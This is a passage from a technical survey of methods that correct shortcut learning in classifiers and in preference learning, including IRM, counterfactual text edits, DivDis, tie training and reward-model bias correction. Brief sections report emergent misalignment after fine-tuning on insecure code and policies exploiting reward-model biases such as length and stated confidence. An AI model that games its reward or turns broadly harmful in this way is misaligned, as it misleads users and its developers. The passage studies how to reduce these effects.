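This has to hold for both values of $r$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $w_s(1-2w_c) = 0$, so either the background has no weight or the bird has a weight of one half. Putting $w_c = \tfrac12$ back gives $w_s^2 = (1-\sigma^2)/4$, which is zero when $\sigma^2 = 1$. Apart from a model that always outputs zero, the only solution is a weight of 0.5 on the bird and none on the background, so two sources were enough to remove the shortcut without background labels.

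The penalty has to be strong. At $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary training on the pooled data. In this example, the model that uses only the bird scores better than the ordinary model on the combined objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 52. A developer who did not know the answer would have to find such a value by trial, and validating on pooled data would lead them to choose a smaller one.

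More serious doubts come from theory. In the best-known criticism, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can still rely on spurious features when there are too few environments. The practical penalty can also fail in a way that more environments would not fix. If the view of the bird is clearer, with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the equation has another solution, with a weight of 0.5 on the bird and about 0.35 on the background. This solution satisfies the equation for every value of $r$ and has a lower average loss than the bird-only model, so training would select it even with an enormous $\lambda$. It classifies 99% of matching photographs and 66% of mismatched ones correctly, compared with 92% of both for the bird-only model.

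The failure arises because the penalty checks only whether the output needs scaling. Comparing the losses, as a related method called REx does, would have revealed the problem, because the biased model's loss is 0.18 in the first source and 0.29 in the second, while the other model's loss is 0.33 in both. REx would have trouble if one source had blurrier photographs, since the losses would then differ for a harmless reason.

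Experiments with IRM have been discouraging too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, included it in the comparison where they found ordinary training so hard to beat. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) summarises later work as finding, in both theory and experiment, that IRM generalises poorly. But Salaudeen and colleagues' objection to such test sets applies here too, so the experiments cannot show how IRM compares when the link between background and label reverses.

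Researchers have also tried to infer the environments. *EIIL*, described in the 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues, divides the data so that an ordinary model violates the IRM condition as much as possible. Developers can then run group DRO on the parts. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% on Waterbirds for EIIL tuned with group labels, while Fazla and Hashemi report 77.2% and list EIIL as using no group labels. If both descriptions are right, tuning with group labels may raise worst-group accuracy by about six points.

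### Against well-tuned ordinary training

Small differences in the table of scores mean little, because the research groups did not run the methods under the same conditions. Later papers often copy scores from earlier ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its group DRO and GEORGE scores from earlier papers, along with the Waterbirds and CelebA scores for JTT, DFR and others. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists the same scores for group DRO, JTT and DFR as the table above.

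Copying would matter less if different research groups got the same results. On a version of coloured digits in which colour matches the class 99.5% of the time, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 0% for LfF, while Fazla and Hashemi report 77.0%. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report 62.6% and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. Balancing only the two classes, which needs no group labels, gives 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's results but 62.8% in Yang and colleagues'. A method that scores 83% would therefore beat the lowest of these Waterbirds baselines by about 20 percentage points and the highest by about 2.

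In a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training (ERM) could match or beat methods designed for fairness, and that no method was best on all datasets. RandAug, which applies random changes to training images and was not designed to correct biases, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. But the benchmark selected its ERM models for fairness as well as accuracy, so tuning them still depended on knowing the groups. The results are good evidence that the choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method, but not that developers can ignore groups.

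Ordinary training (ERM) does worse when the test reverses the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes a test on handwritten digits that reversed the training link between digit and writing style. The two best methods, one of which included rebalancing, improved on ERM by about 10%, and the others by 3% to 9%. In *MIMM-X* (2025), which used medical images, most methods scored close to 50% when the links were reversed. Only rebalancing and the paper's own method generalised well, and the paper's method scored highest, at 70.4%. Simple rebalancing therefore remains competitive when developers know the spurious feature and have some examples of every group.

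Reweighting may help less when models predict a number instead of a class. In one test in *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), the overall error was 0.33 with ERM and 0.34 with reweighting. Reweighting lowered the average error from 0.34 to 0.30 for combinations with few training examples and from 0.59 to 0.53 for combinations with none, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.33 for combinations with many. *NeuronTune* (2025) notes a similar trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy in many methods for classifiers.

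All the corrections that use groups also assume that the images within each group will stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this assumption by changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most of the existing methods. On coloured digits, a similar change within the minority group greatly reduced the accuracy of last-layer retraining. The paper's own method, which also accounts for changes within each group, held up better. The worst-group score of a model trained on only 56 waterbirds from the minority group may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another species in another forest.

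## Using people's knowledge of which features should count

Almost all of the corrections so far needed some photographs in which the background is misleading. Suppose someone deletes the 50 mismatched photographs from the collection and then compares two rules, one that identifies birds by the background and one that recognises every bird correctly.

| Photograph | Number in training set | Answer by bird | Answer by background |
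|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird on land | 475 | Landbird | Landbird |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | 0 | Landbird | Waterbird |

Both rules have zero loss on the training photographs and on any held-out ones from the same source. Reweighting can't separate them, because two of the groups have no examples to weight. Which rule the model learns depends on how easy each feature is to learn, not on what people want.

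*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives classifying birds by habitat as an alternative purpose. Someone with that purpose could use the same 950 photographs with the same labels. A method that receives only the photographs and labels has no information about which of the two purposes is intended, so it can't be reliably right for both. More photographs of the same kind or a better algorithm wouldn't supply that information. It has to come from another source, such as people who know what the classifier is for.

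In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested existing methods in this situation by removing the mismatched groups from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training, 26.5% with JTT and 47.1% with group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Editing text until its label changes

People can supply the missing judgement by creating examples on which the rules disagree. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks.

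The editors don't have to name any spurious feature. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. If the editors keep the word, the revised versions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews that contain it. The word then appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

A revision took about five minutes and cost \$0.65. The whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost \$10,778. The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews for a linear classifier and for BERT.

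| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The two bottom rows are the fair comparison because they have the same number of reviews. Adding revisions lowered the score on original reviews by less than two points and raised it on revised ones by far more. But the same pool of workers wrote the revised reviews for both training and testing, and a model can learn their habits. BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time.

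Tests on other sources avoid this problem. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained with revisions did better than models trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained about four to five points.

For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels. The same hypothesis therefore appeared with different labels, which should make the hypothesis alone less useful for predicting the label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on a mixture of the same size that included the edited pairs.

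### Features that editors leave alone

Weakening an artefact did not make models better at inference in general. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and on 8,300 ordinary ones. The two models did about equally well on the more varied MultiNLI. Training on the edited data did work better than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but any extra data would have helped. Because edits repeat most of the original wording, the edited set contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, as earlier work had found, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

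Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the result to the words that editors leave unchanged. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" so that it contradicts the premise. The word "two" now appears with both labels, so it seems as irrelevant as "horror" did in the reviews. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Training on the edited pair can therefore make a model rely less on numbers than it would have without the edit.

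A linear model provably stops relying on any spurious features if editors change every core feature and the model is trained on enough of the edited data. If the edited features carry too little of the core signal, the model can do worse than one trained without edits.

They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

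| Training data (1,400 pairs) | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about four points and reduced accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose, which supports their explanation.

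The edits strengthened one of the biases they were supposed to remove, because editors often used negation to write contradictions, a habit already common in SNLI. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk by one of the researchers (He, 2022), reports that among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradictions made up 52% of the originals and 66% of the edited ones. On MultiNLI examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, the model trained on edits scored 55.7%, and the one trained on ordinary pairs scored 63.3%.

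The edits may have worked better on film reviews because a review's sentiment depends mostly on opinion words, which editors naturally change, while a sentence can contradict another in many more ways. The models in these studies are also old and small, and the edits already helped BERT more than RoBERTa, which was trained on more text.

### Describing what the dataset left out

Datasets sometimes leave out a useful feature. For example, a rotated 6 looks like a 9, so a classifier trained on mostly upright digits will fail on a batch of upside-down ones. If the dataset recorded rotation, developers could use it to define groups. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) ask people to supply the missing information.

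Annotators see each training example with its label and describe in their own words what else might explain the label. They need the label because without it they would have no more information than the classifier. For example, someone who sees what looks like a 9 labelled "6" can work out that the image is upside down. The descriptions are used only in training, so the finished model needs only the ordinary inputs.

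Let $x$ be the inputs, $y$ the label and $c$ the unrecorded feature that the description stands in for. Training looks for the model $\theta$ that does best on its worst slice of the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid x,c\big]\Big].$$

Here $Q$ can be any slice that makes up at least a chosen share of the training distribution. The inner average covers all the labels that occur with the same $x$ and $c$. Without it, the worst slice would consist of the examples the model gets wrong, including ones with unpredictable labels. Since hardly any two examples have exactly the same $x$ and $c$, the method shares losses between examples with similar inputs and similarly worded descriptions, which makes it focus on whole groups of similar examples where the model does badly.

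In the digit experiment, 10% of the 4,000 training images were upside down, another 10% were partly covered, and all the test images were upside down. Workers answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without knowing which transformations were possible. A simple linear classifier scored 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the workers' descriptions, and 52% with the true transformations, so the descriptions gave more than half of the improvement that the true transformations gave.

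A more realistic test used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. Most of the training records came from Manhattan, and all the test records came from Brooklyn. The descriptions raised accuracy from 60.5% to about 62%. The workers were not asked about location, but they mentioned things such as racism, drugs and weapons, and these words helped predict the borough. Annotators can therefore help without identifying the feature that will change, as long as what they write is related to it. But the gain was small, and both experiments used simple models.

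### Marking what a model should ignore

People can also point directly to the part of an input that should not count. In 2017, Andrew Ross and colleagues proposed asking them to mark irrelevant parts of training examples and penalising a model for being sensitive to those parts. With $A_{nd} = 1$ if someone marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat p_{nk}\right)^{2},$$

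where $\hat p_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$. The derivative measures how much a small change to that input would change the model's log-probabilities.

The two-feature model shows how penalising sensitivity to the background helps when the training data don't show which feature should count. Suppose the background matches the bird in every training photograph, and the bird feature has noise variance 1. Least squares gives the background a weight of 1 and the bird a weight of 0. In a linear model, the sensitivity to the background is its weight $w_s$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_s^2$. At $\lambda = 10$, the background's weight falls to 0.05 and the bird's rises to 0.48. Accuracy on mismatched photographs, which are absent from training, rises from 0% to about 82%. Ridge regularisation would not have achieved this, because it also penalises the bird's weight.

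Later methods apply the idea to a classifier's attention maps. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) lists versions that use boxes around objects, exact outlines, records of where people looked, and descriptions in words. All of these require extra work from annotators, so the paper instead uses traces they leave unintentionally while labelling images. *Robustar* (2022) is a software tool that lets users inspect training images and directly mark the pixels that contain spurious features.

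A penalty of this kind can make the explanation look right without changing what the model uses. A derivative measures only the effect of small changes, and a network can ignore slight changes to a lake but still give a different answer when a forest replaces it. Attention maps have a similar problem, since the heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested highlighted a tag even when the network ignored it. Developers should therefore check the result with counterfactual pairs instead of another map. Marking regions also can't exclude a feature that has no separate location, such as the bird's texture.

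### Training several rules and choosing one

In the methods above, people give their judgement before or during training. Lee and colleagues ask for it only once there are several finished rules to choose from. Their method, *DivDis*, trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. The heads must all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on the unlabelled examples.

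Simply rewarding disagreement would not work. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the bird head on the unlabelled photographs disagrees as much as possible, yet it uses the same feature. DivDis instead makes the heads' predictions close to statistically independent. For heads $f_i$ and $f_j$ with predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, it minimises their mutual information,

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

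If the unlabelled photographs contain the four combinations of bird and background equally often, a bird head and a background head have a mutual information of 0. Two bird heads have 0.69, and so do a bird head and its opposite. The full loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\big\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled data. The last term keeps each head's distribution of predicted labels close to an expected distribution $p(y)$, so that a head can't become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

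A person then labels the few examples on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. For the birds, one photograph of a duck in a forest could be enough. Someone can instead choose the head that responds to the right part of the picture, though this again relies on heat maps.

On Waterbirds with no mismatched training photographs, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. With four labels, it did better than ordinary training or last-layer retraining did with 128. The older methods had no access to the unlabelled photographs, so the comparison mainly shows how useful such photographs are when they contain the missing combinations. If bird and background were also perfectly linked in the unlabelled set, those photographs could not separate the heads.

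DivDis has less of an advantage when the training data do contain mismatched examples. With settings chosen using group labels, it scored 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds data, slightly below JTT's 86.7%, and 55.0% on CelebA, where JTT scored 81.1%. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%. The improvement from DivDis was small on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is the chest drain. For patients without a drain, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 71.7% to 73.7%.

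At least one head must also have learned the wanted rule. In one test, each image combined four small pictures, any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits scored 99.4%, but the best head for CIFAR-10 photographs, the hardest of the four picture types, scored only 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A person choosing among these heads could not have found a good photograph classifier.

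### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model can leave the same kind of ambiguity. If developers train a model on code with security flaws, "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously" may both fit the examples. Researchers have found that models trained this way sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result they call *emergent misalignment*.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025 to influence which rule the model learns without changing the training data. They first use interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to find directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is the list of activations, the model continues with

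$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

If $h$ contained one number for the bird and one for the background, removing the background direction would leave only the number for the bird, so training could reduce the loss only by using that number. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the method made misaligned answers about ten times less common without reducing performance on the training task.

This requires the concept to have directions that people can find and recognise, and it works best when the task doesn't need the concept. He distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a film's title in a review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not". A model should ignore the title, but it has to consider "not" together with what is being negated. In an experiment on natural language inference, He and colleagues repeatedly projected a spurious feature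 out of a model's representation. They concluded that removing a necessary feature, such as the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, can also remove core features that depend on it.

### What people must know, and what happens when they are wrong

The methods differ mainly in what they require people to know in advance.

| Method | What people must know | What they need not know |
|---|---|---|
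| Editing text | Every important way to change the label | The spurious features |
| Describing unrecorded features | What else might explain an example | Which feature will shift |
| Marking regions | Which parts are irrelevant | How the model uses them |
| Choosing among heads | The right label for a few disputed examples | Any of the features |
| Removing concepts | Which internal concepts are unwanted | Examples on which the concept misleads |

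Choosing among heads requires the least from people, but it needs unlabelled data from the new setting. Marking regions and removing concepts don't need that data, but someone must already know which features the model should not use.

When people disagree about which words to change in a text, the variety may be useful if their edits are valid, because a wider range of edits covers more of the core features. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two editors. On average, only 25.5% of the changes made by either editor were made by both, and the overlap was smaller for longer reviews. The researchers kept one version of each review, chosen at random, but keeping both might have helped.

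Random mistakes tend to reduce the benefit gradually. Srivastava and colleagues shuffled between 2% and 75% of the workers' descriptions and found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line. With all the descriptions shuffled, accuracy on the digits was 42%, so it fell by about 0.6 points for each 10% shuffled. When people choose between two heads, collecting a few more labels can also correct for carelessness. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong only about 0.9% of the time.

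Collecting more labels doesn't help when annotators share a misunderstanding of the task. If 60% of annotators think the task is to classify habitats, a majority of 101 annotators will choose the background head about 98% of the time. Recording their disagreement would at least show that the instructions need to be clearer.

The most dangerous mistake is to exclude a core feature. For example, someone might penalise a satellite image classifier for using texture, which such classifiers often need. If a spurious feature predicts the label equally well in the training data, the model can use that feature instead and lose no accuracy on held-out images from the same source. To discover the mistake, developers would need correctly labelled examples for which the two features predict different labels.

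## Correcting biases in preference learning

Developers can correct a bias in preference learning by changing the comparisons or the reward model's scores. Either correction is harder to check than a correction to a classifier, because the policy writes new answers that nobody can test until training has produced them.

### Making the biased answer lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the five biases they had measured by adding comparisons in which the biased answer is rejected. To correct for jargon, they took comparisons from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. The label stayed the same, whereas in the edited film reviews the edit reversed it. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old, and fine-tuned existing reward models on the result.

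On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The gap between how often the models and people chose the biased answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The averages include both decreases and increases. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the increases overcorrection, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

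The method makes this likely because the rejected answer in each new comparison always has more of the feature, so these comparisons don't show how much of it people want. Suppose chosen answers in the original data are 0.1 units longer than rejected ones on average, and the chosen answer in each new comparison is 1 unit shorter than the rejected one. Once the new comparisons make up more than one eleventh of the combined data, chosen answers are shorter on average, and the first step of training gives length a negative weight.

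### Comparisons that neither side should win

Moya and colleagues avoid this problem with *tie training*. A tie is a pair of equally good answers with different spurious features. They label one of the two answers as chosen at random, so each side wins half the time, and train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

A short calculation shows what this does to the weights. Let $d$ be the difference in spurious features between the two answers. Their core features are the same, so the margin is $m = \beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top d$ and the core weights have no part in it. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

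$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$, which equals $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_{\theta_c} = 0, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s} = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

If length has a weight of 0.5, the answers differ by 2 units and $\beta = 1$, then $m = 1$ and the gradient on the length weight is 0.46, so gradient descent lowers the weight. If the weight were −0.5, the gradient would be −0.46 and the weight would rise. At a weight of zero, the gradient is zero. On average, then, ties pull a spurious weight towards zero and never past it. This depends on the labels being random. If the shorter answer always won the ties, the model would learn to prefer short answers.

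With small margins, one can also calculate where training ends. If a share $\alpha$ of the data are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties,

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\left(\Sigma + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\right)^{-1}\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma^{\text{tie}}$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ over the ties and is zero except in the block for spurious features. Ridge regularisation has the same form but penalises every weight, whereas ties penalise only the weights on spurious features.

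The table continues the earlier example in which people judge by quality alone but the model observes quality with noise. The ties come from editing the length of a single answer by amounts with variance 1.

| Share of ties in the data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Four fifths | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The weight on quality rises slightly, although ties never act on it directly. The model still has to fit the ordinary comparisons, so as the weight on length falls, quality accounts for some of the preferences that length had explained.

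If a tie pairs two separately written answers that happen to be equally good, the model's estimates of their quality will have different errors, so one answer will wrongly score higher than the other. When such ties make up half the data, the weight on quality falls to 0.12 and the weight on length to 0.07, so length keeps more than half of quality's influence. Making ties by editing one answer is safer because the model's errors on the two versions are then probably much the same.

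In the hotel experiment, where a language model had learned to use irrelevant attributes such as lobby size, ties helped a good deal.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Irrelevant attributes no longer follow quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Relation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In this table, the model trained with ties did better when the attributes were misleading than when they carried no information. We would expect the opposite from a model that still used the attributes a little. Perhaps the two test sets differ in difficulty, or the combinations in one of them were less familiar to the model. The improvement over ordinary DPO is large on both.

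In the tests with small neural networks, ties made little visible difference when there were few comparisons. Most of the error then came from the limited sample, which ties do not address.

It is still unclear how best to make ties, or pairs of equally good answers, for real preference data. Developers who know the spurious feature can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as length, tone and formatting, they can edit each one while preserving the content. Moya and colleagues also suggest building tie-like pairs from answers to different requests, which would vary many features at once without anyone having to name them. Approximate ties seem to be good enough, but someone still has to judge whether two answers are about equally good. For example, shortening an answer by removing useful detail makes it worse, so the two versions are not a tie.

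### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both answers equally, because $m = 0$ and the gradient is therefore zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) works out how to pick the useful ties from a pool.

They measure reliance by the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin, $E = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s)^2\big]$, and estimate how much a small extra weight on tie $j$ would reduce it:

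$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary comparisons. The $\tanh$ factor is the strength of the push. The factor in angle brackets measures whether the push goes in a helpful direction once the ordinary comparisons have pulled back, and $K_s$ describes how strongly they do so. It can have the wrong sign, in which case the tie increases reliance.

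Computing $K_s$ for a language model takes a lot of compute, and computing $\nabla_s E$ requires knowing the spurious features. The margin $m_j$ avoids both problems because the model only has to score the two answers. If the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the expected value of $A_j$ is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. The expected $A_j$ is then about 76 times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.2, so the low-compute rule is to take the ties with the largest absolute margins.

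The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the hotel task and a second task about emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always preferred. That answer usually had more emojis in training, but fewer in testing. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy when the relation was reversed was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, and on emojis it took 500. The rule that needs less compute matched the other on hotels and beat it on emojis.

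Selection reduces the amount of training on ties, and perhaps the work of checking them by hand, but not the work of producing them, because the whole pool must exist before anyone can rank it. Ranking also requires a model already trained on the ordinary comparisons, and the researchers then trained a new model from scratch.

*Patterning*, a method by George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet, uses a similar estimate of sensitivity but adds no pairs. Moya and colleagues describe it as reweighting existing comparisons to change a reward model's behaviour in a desired direction.

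### Correcting the score

Developers can also leave the comparisons alone and adjust the finished reward model. The simplest way is to estimate how much a feature contributes to the score and subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write many such methods in one form. Let $\Phi$ be a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and stated confidence, and let $\tilde R$ be the reward model's score. A linear regression of the score on the features gives the coefficients

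$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R],$$

and the corrected score is $\tilde R - g_i\phi_i$. If the regression gives length 0.3 points per 100 tokens, the correction takes away 0.3 points per 100 tokens. On the answers used for the regression, the coefficient for length is then exactly zero and the others are unchanged. Other methods follow the same idea with a curve in place of a straight line, or, like ODIN, build the separation of length from quality into the reward model itself.

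Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for the feature inside the model instead of measuring it in the text. Their method, *mechanistic reward shaping*, averages the final-layer activations $h$ over each of two sets of answers, such as long and short correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. The method removes the component of $h$ along $p$ before the model computes the score. Concept ablation uses the same projection, but here the reward model needs no further training.

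If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the projection subtracts $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$ from it, so this method also removes an estimated contribution. It treats any average difference between the long and short answers as "length". If the long answers also explain their steps better, the projection removes some of the score they receive for that.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared each incorrect answer with a correct one, written either concisely (171 words on average) or at length (477). The older models scored the correct answer higher much more often when it was long. Several recent ones did the opposite and often ranked a long correct answer below an incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction narrowed the gap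 in accuracy between long and concise answers in both groups, without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. A fixed length penalty would have made the recent models worse.

The method also worked on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, each model scored the direct wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where it did not. That is close to what people would want, because hedging then depends on whether the model can identify the correct answer.

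The correction was not effective against sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction captures either bias, partly because such features are mixed up with quality and with one another.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Because spurious features are correlated with one another, removing the reward for one may only make the policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and produced it in a full training run. Similarly, correcting for the background in the pictures of cars could increase reliance on the nearby object.

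They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model by reinforcement learning, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They used $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. As the penalty rose, the policy changed as follows.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
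| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

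Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. But the experiment doesn't show that the policy switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Shorter answers may simply leave a small model less room to work out or qualify an answer, and accuracy fell by 15 points, much more than confidence rose. The researchers also set the penalty by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. If this reward model was among the recent ones that already gave long answers lower scores, there was no preference for length to remove, and the penalty added a new bias. The result is still a clear warning about length penalties, but the evidence for substitution comes from one small policy trained against one reward model.

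### Telling success from substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. They check whether the true quality of the answers changes, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes on average.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
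|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which answers someone used to estimate the correction, and Lamparth and colleagues treat that sensitivity as a failure of its own. (The taxonomy ignores the direction of a change. A length correction that happened to make a policy less flattering would count as contaminated.)

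They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can, in general, distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The effect of a correction also depends on how features correlate in the reference model's own answers. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each unit of quality, length and confidence, and a correction removes exactly the half point for length. Suppose also that the three features are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, each with variance 1. Under the formula for the best policy, the average of each feature then moves by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, removing the length term changes average quality by −0.5 times the correlation between quality and length, and average confidence by −0.5 times the correlation between confidence and length.

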